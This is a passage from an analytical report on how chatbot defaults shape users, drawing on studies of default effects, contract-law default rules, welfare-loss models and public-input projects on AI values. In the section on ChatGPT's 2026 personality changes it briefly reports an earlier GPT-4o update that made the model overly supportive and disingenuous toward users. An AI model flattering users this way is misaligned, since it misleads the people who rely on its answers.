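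Both figures concern model choice, not values. A person can accept the latest model and still tell it to argue like a socialist, and a devoted user of GPT-4o may never have given it a political instruction. The figures are direct evidence that few people switch models when the product selects one automatically, but only weak evidence of how many would change a political default.

### Instructions during a conversation

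Users steer models in conversation more often than the figures on model choice might suggest. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in 30% of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Anthropic's examples include asking it to challenge mistaken assumptions and to admit uncertainty. These instructions concern Claude's manner, although a request for pushback could also affect a conversation about taxes.

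The sample included only substantive conversations with several exchanges, and its users were probably early adopters, so the share across all conversations is likely to be lower. The share of people who ever give such an instruction could be much higher, since someone who leaves the defaults in place in most conversations may still change them in a few. If every conversation had an independent 30% chance of containing an instruction, 97% of users would give at least one in ten conversations (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because many of the instructions are likely to come from the same people.

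Anthropic also found that users refined their work over successive messages in 85.7% of the conversations. The figure is high partly because Anthropic selected conversations with several exchanges, but it shows that many users don't treat the first answer as final. Someone who finds an answer about taxes one-sided can say so in the next message.

Many requests also already contain a viewpoint. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 40% of messages asked ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and that about two-thirds of writing requests asked it to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user had supplied. A user who pastes in a letter opposing a wealth tax and asks for better grammar has already supplied the position. The default matters more for the 49% of messages that seek information or advice, but the WildChat count described earlier suggests that conflicts between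 values are rare in ordinary requests. Most people may therefore keep a political default because they seldom ask questions that it affects.

The model also steers users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 825,000 exchanges from 300 regular ChatGPT users who had obtained their histories under European data protection law and donated them. Users followed a direction that the model had proposed in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6%. The model proposed nothing in the rest. A suggested next step resembles a default because the user can accept it with one word, but these users followed only about 43% of the suggestions they received. However, the share of conversations in which they followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period. Longer conversations would raise that share even if people accepted suggestions at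 the same rate, because they offer more chances to accept one.

### Personalization without a choice

People who leave their settings alone may not get the answer a researcher would get from a blank prompt. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which uses the same donated histories, explains that ChatGPT updates its memory without the user having to ask when it predicts that something will be useful in later conversations.

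Wang and colleagues compared recommendations from people's own accounts with those from a model with no memory, on nine subjects including films, restaurants and companies. When the researchers sent the company question directly to the models, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers and Patagonia in 91%. The figures fell to 35% and 37% when participants asked it through their own accounts. Personalization may not explain all of this difference, because a chat product can have its own system prompt and tools. But the researchers also gave the models invented user profiles, which usually produced even more variety than real accounts.

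Memory complicates the claim that most people get M(x, ∅), the answer to an empty steering input. Many may instead get an answer shaped by remembered information they never meant as an instruction. They are still using the default, because it includes the rule for using remembered information, and someone who has never opened the settings has left that rule in place.

### Inertia and satisfaction

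Even an exact count of people who had changed a value setting would not show whether the rest were content. Let d be the share of users who would prefer another setting if they considered the matter, and let a be the share of those who actually change it. The share who keep the default is

K = 1 − d · a

A developer who sees that 95% of users keep a default cannot tell from that figure how many want something else. Perhaps 5% do and all of them have changed it, or perhaps half do and only one in ten of them has changed it.

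Comparing similar people under different defaults helps separate the two explanations, because their preferences should be roughly the same. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea made this comparison in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), using a large US company's retirement savings plan. New employees originally had to sign up if they wanted to join. In April 1998 the company began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out, with 3% of their pay going into a low-risk money market fund. Participation was 86% among employees hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired during the year before. Most participants under the new rule kept both the 3% rate and the fund, a combination that very few employees had chosen for themselves.

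The employees were not randomly assigned to the two rules, but a sudden change in what new staff wanted is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The study is good evidence that defaults can strongly affect an important decision. It is less direct evidence about chatbots, because joining a pension plan takes paperwork and some financial knowledge, whereas a user can change an answer about taxes by typing a sentence.

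Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of default effects, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, this is roughly equivalent to raising the share who choose an option from 50% to about 75% by making it the default. The effects varied widely, and were larger for consumer decisions than for environmental ones, so the average cannot predict the effect for a chatbot.

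Published averages may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results and studies that find little may never appear. Researchers dispute how much this affects the evidence on nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with the largest effects from changes to the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data with a correction for this publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to only about 52%.

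The correction depends on assumptions about which results are missing, and it estimates an average over very different interventions. Maier and colleagues themselves noted that the effects varied enough for some nudges still to work. The dispute is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the average default effect, but a much weaker reason to doubt the pension result, which is a difference of 37 percentage points in company records.

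### The search-engine experiment

A field experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, is a closer comparison. Web search, like a chat assistant, is free for most people, they use it often, and changing the default takes little effort. The researchers wanted to know why so many people in the United States use Google on their computers, and compared three treatments:

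- Some Google users had to choose actively between search engines. This raised the market share of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, by only 1.1 percentage points.
- Others received money to use Bing for two weeks. Of those who accepted, 33% preferred to continue with it afterwards.
- For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, and many people did not switch back.

The effort of switching was probably not the main thing keeping people with Google, since an active choice moved relatively few of them. Most preferred Google when asked, partly because of a low opinion of Bing that changed with experience. The third result also suggests that many people paid little attention to which search engine they were using. The researchers estimate that correcting people's beliefs and removing obstacles to choice would together raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

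For chat assistants, this suggests that offering a menu of political outlooks on the first screen might change little, because users would pick what they knew or what sounded normal. Changing the default could still affect many people, some of whom would not notice. The analogy is imperfect because the values behind an answer, unlike a search engine, have no name or logo. Chatbot users should therefore be less likely to pay attention to the default, although no one appears to have tested this with a similar experiment.

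### The Microsoft Word figure

Articles about software design often say that 95% of people never change their settings. The figure comes from *Do Users Change Their Settings?*, a 2011 blog post by the usability researcher Jared Spool. He and his colleagues had asked people to send in the file where Microsoft Word stored its settings, and found that fewer than 5% had changed any of them.

The post is an anecdote from a usability consultant, who published no data and did not explain how he chose the participants. It also concerns an old version of one desktop program. It is therefore very weak evidence for a rate of 95% in any other product, and the figure should not be applied to chat assistants.

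Word could save documents automatically, but this was off by default. Users told Spool they left it off because they assumed Microsoft had a reason for the setting. According to Spool, it was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder and nobody had given him the proper values. Users can similarly assume that a language model's balanced or partisan answer was chosen deliberately, when it may be a by-product of how its developers pooled preferences.

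### Why people keep defaults

Research on defaults usually gives three reasons why people keep them: changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, or they treat it as the reference point and see any change as a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects in studies where they seemed to work as a recommendation or a reference point.

Effort is the weakest explanation for why users of chat assistants keep the defaults when they already know what they want. Typing "argue for the tax" takes a few seconds. Making the change permanent takes more effort, since the user has to find the right menu and put their outlook into words. A blank box for custom instructions is harder to fill in than a list of options. *Offscript* reports that the people whose instructions appear in *Epistemic Alignment* had ten recurring difficulties in telling the model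 how to find and present knowledge, even though they cared enough to discuss the subject online.

Defaults can matter even when changing them takes almost no effort. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The decision was hypothetical and the sample small, but participants could change the default answer with a click, so something other than effort must explain most of the difference.

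Chatbot users probably have a strong tendency to read defaults as advice. People can recognize a pension default as a setting, but a chatbot's default on taxes comes as an answer to the user's own question, often with reasons. A user may take a balanced answer as a sign that the evidence is balanced, or a recommendation as the result of careful analysis. Few would think of the answer as one of several defaults the developer could have chosen.

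The reference-point explanation fits the reaction to GPT-4o's retirement, when people who had become used to its personality experienced the replacement as a loss. The explanation probably applies less to an answer about taxes, because most people never see the alternative answers and have no strong attachment to the one they got. It could matter more for someone who has discussed politics with the same assistant for months.

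Users may also keep the defaults because they don't know there was a choice. Anthropic's data are consistent with this but don't establish it. When Claude produced a document, program or similar output, users were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format than in other conversations, but 3.1 points less likely to ask it to explain its reasoning. Users can easily see that a table would be clearer than a paragraph, but they can't see an argument that the model left out. Anthropic notes that users may check the output elsewhere, so asking for reasoning less often may not mean that they accept the output uncritically.

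People also miss practices that companies disclose. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a June 2026 survey, 53% of respondents were unaware or unsure that AI companies use conversations for training. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in that result, and the question was not about values. Still, the result suggests that companies can publish a policy, or a model specification, without users knowing about it.

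### Reasons to think users are satisfied

Some people keep a default because they like it. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people on both sides of an issue gave GPT 5.4's default political answers fairly high approval. Conservatives approved somewhat more of a deliberately balanced answer, so at least some of them had a reason to change the default, but many people would reasonably decide that so small a gain was not worth changing a setting.

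Users may also keep a default because they have deliberately chosen to trust someone else's judgment. A user may want a general assistant to describe several views, and may know that adding one sentence to a prompt would get a different answer. Such a user has no reason to save a political profile, and it would be wrong to call them passive.

Leaving the defaults unchanged is stronger evidence that users are satisfied with visible features, such as length, format and tone, than with a hidden slant. It can indicate approval of a slant only if users have noticed it.

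### ChatGPT's January 2026 personality change

On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. OpenAI's release notes list this as a system prompt update, which is a change to the instructions the model receives, and mention no retraining. Users could still select another base style or adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use in the personalization menu.

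Everyone who used the model and had not chosen another style got the new personality automatically. OpenAI did not publish how many people that was. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in July 2025. If all of them had used this model and one in ten had chosen another style (both assumptions are invented), the edit to the system prompt would have reached 630 million people. The real number was probably smaller, but still far larger than the number any individual user's instructions could reach.

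The January edit was one of several changes to ChatGPT's defaults in early 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 10 | Shorter thinking time at the Standard and Light levels |
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| February 3 | Another small cut to Standard thinking time |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured in tone |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer unnecessary caveats |
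| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers to prolong a conversation |

These edits concern tone, style and speed, and OpenAI announced no change to how the model treats political questions. They are therefore evidence of how a change to a default spreads, not of a change in values. But tone can affect substance, as in an earlier update that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes. That update relied too much on short-term user feedback and made the model overly supportive and disingenuous. A user who said that the rich should pay more tax might have received praise for the idea instead of the arguments against it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that the default personality deeply affects how people experience and trust ChatGPT.

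Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, including two voice versions whose system prompts differed by a few sentences. One had instructions to be spirited and open about feelings, and the other had instructions to be formal and efficient. The model's messages contained more emotional cues in the first version, but users' messages showed no matching pattern. In a separate survey of 4,076 voice users, both ordinary and heavy users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality. People may therefore notice and dislike a new default without changing how they write to the model.

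Users who choose another setting can still be affected by the developer's edits, because the developer also controls what each option does. When OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times on January 10, it unintentionally shortened the Extended level as well, so users who had chosen longer thinking got less of it until OpenAI restored the level on February 4.

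## Choosing a default that most people will keep

If few people change a default, whoever sets it is choosing for nearly everyone. Contract lawyers and economists have theories about how to make such a choice well, which they developed for court rulings and pension plans. A chatbot developer faces a similar problem, having to decide for people who haven't said what they want, only some of whom will speak up later.

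### Defaults in contract law

Contracts rarely cover everything that can go wrong. Courts fill the gaps with default rules, which the parties could have replaced by writing different terms. The usual advice is to choose the term that most parties would have wanted. This majoritarian default saves most people the trouble of writing the term themselves.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party does not want. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that such a "penalty default" is meant to make people reveal information by writing a different term into the contract. In American sales law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one. But it won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity, because the parties can easily write one down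 and a court would struggle to guess it.

Ayres and Gertner also discuss an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because most customers would not lose so much from a delay. Under this rule, customers who would lose unusually large amounts have a reason to tell the carrier in advance.

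For a steerable model, the majoritarian default is the answer most users would have asked for. The closest thing to a penalty default is declining to answer until the user names a viewpoint. A penalty default works only if users notice that they need to state a viewpoint. They will notice a refusal, but they may mistake a slanted answer for an ordinary one, so making the default more slanted would not reliably lead them to state their values.

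People may also have a reason to stay silent. In a later reply, *Majoritarian Defaults*, Ayres and Gertner credit Barry Adler with pointing out that people who reveal private information can lose the favorable price they get while the other side cannot tell them apart from everyone else. Similarly, chatbot users may not want to state their politics because they worry that the company will store the information or that the model will start flattering them. A penalty default would then pressure people who only want privacy. Boardman notes that scholars still disagree about which legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults.

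Majoritarian defaults also have a defense besides saving effort. In *Democratic Defaults* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Stone argues that the law should provide neutral benchmarks to help the parties work out for themselves how to fill a gap, and a reasonably just result if they fail. A balanced answer to the tax question could serve both purposes, since it helps users form a view and is tolerable for those who never ask for anything else.

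### Central defaults, unattractive defaults and forced choices

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied what happens when people must make a choice. Until November 1997, a large US financial company required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Only 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone system, and employees stayed out of the plan unless they called. Three months after hiring, employees who had received the form were 28 percentage points more likely to have joined. Their average savings rate was also one that employees under the telephone system took up to 30 months to reach. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but the researchers believe those changes made joining more attractive, which would have narrowed the gap.

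The researchers also built a model of which arrangement is best. A worker wants to save a percentage s of their pay and starts at a default of d. Staying at the default costs the worker L = κ(s − d)² in each period, where κ is a constant, so a default twice as far from what they want costs four times as much. Opting out has a one-time cost c, which varies at random between periods because people are busier at some times than others. The worker opts out as soon as c falls below a cutoff c*. The total expected loss φ satisfies

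φ = P(c < c*) · E(c | c < c*) + P(c > c*) · (L + φ)

The first term covers acting now, and the second covers waiting and facing the same decision again. Waiting can be sensible because acting may be easier later. But people also procrastinate, and the model represents this with a number β between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of 0.5 gives future effort half the weight of present effort.

Solving the model for opt-out costs spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.75, a range the paper uses in its illustrations, gives these total losses.

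| Cost of staying, per period | Total loss, no procrastination (β = 1) | Total loss, strong procrastination (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forcing everyone to choose in the first period would result in an average loss of 1. People who don't procrastinate never do worse than that with a default. Procrastinators do worse under a fairly bad default because they keep putting off the change, but a terrible default makes them act immediately. In *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues likewise found that an extreme default, far from the average of what people want, is sometimes best.

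Carroll and colleagues prove that, when people procrastinate at all, the best policy is always one of the following:

- A central default, in the middle of the range of what people want, is best if they want similar things and procrastinate little.
- An offset default, near one end of the range, is best if they want very different things and procrastinate little. People far from it change it immediately, and people close to it lose little by waiting.
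- A forced choice is best if people procrastinate a lot. With very strong procrastination, this holds however similar their preferences are.

People want very different answers to political questions, which counts against a central default. But procrastination is probably a minor problem for chatbot users, since they can ask for a different answer in one sentence. Inattention is probably a larger problem, and the economic model leaves it out by assuming that people weigh up the default in every period. An unattractive default has no advantage if people don't realize there is something to change.

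The model also assumes that people know what suits them better than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for how much to save but not for where to invest, because many people know little about investing and treat the default fund as advice. On the tax question, users know their own values better than a developer does, but most know less about the facts than a well-informed source. This is a reason to let users choose the values behind an answer while the language model reports the evidence the same way to everyone.

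### When the minority loses more

In that model, everyone's loss grows at the same rate with distance from the default. On a contested question, the minority may have more at stake than the majority. Suppose that 70% of users prefer answer A and lose 1 if they get B, while 30% prefer B and lose 4 if they get A. Switching costs a user 0.5. (All these numbers are invented.) If a share u of the mismatched users switch, the average cost per person is

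Default A: 0.3 × [4(1 − u) + 0.5u] = 1.2 − 1.05u

Default B: 0.7 × [1(1 − u) + 0.5u] = 0.7 − 0.35u

If nobody switches, the loss per person is 1.2 under default A, the majority's answer, and 0.7 under default B, the minority's answer, so B is the better default. If every mismatched user switches, the loss is 0.15 under A and 0.35 under B, so A is better. The two losses are equal when u, the share of mismatched users who switch, is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%.

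The developer could also offer a compromise answer or make everyone choose. Suppose the compromise leaves each majority user 0.3 worse off, which is too little to make switching worthwhile, and each minority user 1 worse off. Making a choice leaves any user 0.5 worse off.

| Share of mismatched users who would switch | 0% | 50% | 71% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default A | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
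| Default B | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Compromise | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Everyone must choose | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The compromise is the best default until about 77% of mismatched users switch, after which A is better. This result depends on how well the compromise suits the minority. If they lost 2 under it instead of 1, the loss when nobody switched would be 0.81, higher than under default B. In the study by Stray and colleagues, both sides approved of a balanced response almost as much as one that argued their own case, which suggests that a good compromise exists for many American political questions.

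The comparison between A and B also depends on how many users prefer A and how often each group switches. If more than 80% of users preferred A, it would be the better default even if nobody switched. The minority may switch more often than the majority, because switching gains a minority user 3.5 and a majority user only 0.5. If no majority users switched away from B, A would be the better default once about 48% of minority users switched away from A.

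Easier controls strengthen the case for the majority default only if they also lead many more people to switch. If the burden of switching were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the break-even rate would rise from 71% to 96%. People who switched would then lose almost nothing under either default, so nearly all the remaining loss would fall on people who didn't. No company has published how often users change a value default, so a developer cannot assume that a majority default is best just because users can change it.

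### Comparing losses between people

The calculation adds one person's loss of 4 to another person's loss of 1 as if both were measured on the same scale. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins objected that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. We can learn which answer someone prefers from their choices, but they would make the same choices if all their numbers were doubled. If the minority's loss were 2 instead of 4, the loss under default A with no switching would be 0.6, less than B's 0.7, and the conclusion would reverse.

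A developer can't avoid such comparisons by counting how many users prefer each default, because that treats everyone's loss as equal. With a 70–30 split and no switching, B is better whenever a mismatched minority user loses more than 2.33 times as much as a mismatched majority user. The developer only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 2.33, and might be confident of that without knowing the exact ratio.

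Measuring losses is still difficult. A survey can ask people how much an answer bothers them, but some will exaggerate to influence the result. How much they would pay for a different answer depends partly on how rich they are. How many minutes they would spend rewriting it depends less on wealth, but this measure favors people with more free time. Someone who distrusts adding losses together could instead choose the default with the smallest worst loss, though this also requires comparing losses between people. That default is B, under which nobody loses more than 1.

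The calculation also leaves out everyone except the user. Suppose B leads users to harm other people, which adds an average loss of 0.8. If nobody switches, the loss per person is now 1.5 under default B and still 1.2 under default A. If everyone who prefers the other answer switches, 30% of users get B under either default, and the harm to others is the same. A better default therefore reduces only the harm caused by people who would have kept the worse one. To prevent the rest, the developer has to limit what users can ask for.

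On political questions, people disagree about whether an effect is a harm. A chatbot's persuasive argument for higher taxes may change how a user votes, and so affect people who never used the chatbot. Supporters of higher taxes would count that as a benefit and opponents would count it as a harm, so a developer who includes such effects in the calculation is taking a side.

### Asking the public

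A developer needs some evidence of what people prefer before making any of these calculations. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, company employees write most of the documents that set out AI models' values, with some outside consultation. Several projects have consulted larger groups. For Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write rules for a model. In 2025, Meta published Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from several countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about how the company's models should behave, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of the criteria that its participants used.

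| Project | Participants | Task | How it combined answers | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | Rank four responses to each prompt | Rules inferred from the rankings and reasons, then internal review | People who do not read English |
| CoVal | The same people | Rate and write criteria for a good response | Average ratings | The same |
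| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | Propose rules and vote on them | Agreement across opinion groups | People outside the US, and those unfamiliar with AI |
| Community Alignment | Over 3,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the US | Choose between responses | Kept each person's choices | People in all other countries |

In OpenAI's survey, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. Each prompt had four responses, one from GPT-4o and three representing different views of how a model should answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy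 theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the document. The model's rankings may have matched participants' partly because it had learned what people like, even where the written rules did not settle the ranking.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model generated new rules and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher read people's reasons and wrote proposals by hand. Employees then reviewed the proposals, but OpenAI did not check the final versions with participants.

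OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular groups, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change to do more work on safeguards first.

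OpenAI explains that participants judged one conversation at a time and did not have to consider wider effects such as mass persuasion. This is a sensible reason to overrule a survey, because people outside the conversation had no say in the rankings. It also means that public input was only advice, and OpenAI adds that it is less likely to change rules with higher levels of authority.

**CoVal.** The ratings in CoVal record how strongly people feel, which rankings do not. For each prompt, participants rated criteria such as "present arguments for and against" from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The dataset covers 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. In the full version, the weight of a criterion is

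weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 10. Only the person who wrote an added criterion rated it, so one participant could give their own idea the same weight by rating it 10. Averaging also removes the most polarized issues from the score. If the 16 people split evenly between 10 and −10, the criterion's average and weight would both be zero, although everyone cared about it as much as the scale allowed.

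Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. They say it often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the shorter version, the model should avoid personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The parent never stated the family's beliefs, so a model that followed the second criterion might contradict them. The published scoring is also questionable here, because it counts GPT-5's chat version as making that affirmation even though the response leaves a blank for the family's own belief.

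To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the order of the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A default based on such scores would therefore suit the group as a whole better than it would suit many of its members.

**Collective Constitutional AI.** Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people statements written by others and groups together those who vote alike. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two groups, though most statements had broad support in both. The researchers selected statements by multiplying the share of each group that agreed:

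consensus = p₁ × p₂

A rule supported by 90% of a large group and 20% of a small one scores 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). A rule with 60% support in both scores 0.36, even though fewer people overall may support it. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a majority cannot impose a rule that the other group rejects. However, the method leaves out the questions that divide people most, and the developer still needs a default for those.

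The resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. Anthropic trained one small model on each set of rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. The two models' answers reflected similar political views on OpinionQA, the survey test described earlier, although a multiple-choice test could miss differences in longer answers.

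Meta's researchers compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models, and found that the preferences varied much more than the responses. This limits what preference data can capture, because people can't choose a view that no response expresses. Generating several responses from the same model doesn't help if they all reflect similar values. The researchers instead prompted a model to write deliberately different responses, and reward methods trained on people's choices among them learned more of the variation between people. They used this approach to collect the almost 200,000 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset.

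Because the dataset keeps each person's choices, a developer can use it to train a model for a particular group or pool everyone's choices. Pooling them with the standard method again produces a Borda count. The dataset gives the developer better information about what people want, but the developer still has to choose a default.

All the participants in these projects gave their views outside their ordinary use of a product, and none had to keep using the default that resulted. A developer could ask the same people again after they had used the model for a month, which would show whether they want to keep the answer they approved of in a survey.

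### What other remedies cost

A product could ask new users which kind of answer they want before their first conversation. In the earlier example, this makes every user 0.5 worse off, so it is worthwhile only if few people would otherwise switch and no compromise suits both sides. Users would also have to choose before seeing how the options differ, and the search-engine experiment suggests that many would pick whatever sounded familiar. If the product waited until a user's first contested question, people who never raise one would not have to choose.

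A forced choice still needs an outcome for people who ignore it. The company that Carroll and colleagues studied treated an unreturned form as a decision not to join, though it did not publicize this. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Active Choice, Implicit Defaults, and the Incentive to Choose*, studied a scheme in which people who made no choice about home delivery of prescription drugs lost an insurance subsidy. Those who benefited least from the subsidy were the most likely to make no choice. The penalty therefore gave people with the most to lose the strongest reason to choose. A chatbot that refused to answer political questions until users made a choice would have a similar effect, but it would also deny an answer to people who wanted a quick one and had no strong views.

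OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting different perspectives. These could be set by region or community. Suppose that the 70–30 population lives in two regions of equal size, and that 90% prefer A in the first and 50% in the second. If nobody switches, the best single default is B, with an average loss of 0.7 per person. With separate defaults, the first region gets A, with an average loss of 0.4, and the second gets B, with an average loss of 0.5, so the overall average falls to 0.45. But the 10% in the first region who prefer B lose 4 each, when they would lose nothing under the single default.

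Regional defaults thus help the average user but can hurt people who disagree with their neighbors. They also make it easier for governments to apply pressure. Carroll and colleagues mention a related problem with pensions, where employers rarely set different defaults for different employees, partly because of legal concerns about unequal treatment. A default for a community that people choose to join, such as a church or a political group, would fit its members better than one based on location. But someone would still have to decide who speaks for the community, and members would hear fewer opposing arguments.

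**Visible labels.** A short note could tell users that an answer follows a default and that they can ask for another, for example, "I've given both sides. I can argue for one if you prefer." This adds a sentence to each answer and does not require the product to collect anyone's political views. Users may learn to ignore the note, or may read it and still not act. Carroll and colleagues studied employees who had not joined their retirement plan and had received a survey about their savings. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered the survey joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. Only 123 people answered, so the comparison is imprecise, but it shows no sign that being reminded helped.

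Making the alternative easier worked better. Participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points when employers preselected some or all of the options and simplified joining, for example to signing and returning a postcard. A chatbot could follow a balanced answer with buttons that produce the strongest case for either side.

Labels and buttons can also change which default is best. In the 70–30 example, if 20% of mismatched users switch, the loss is 0.63 for B and 0.99 for A. If better labels raised that share to 80%, the loss would be 0.42 for B and 0.36 for A, making A the better default. A developer who adds such controls should therefore measure how many people use them before choosing the default.
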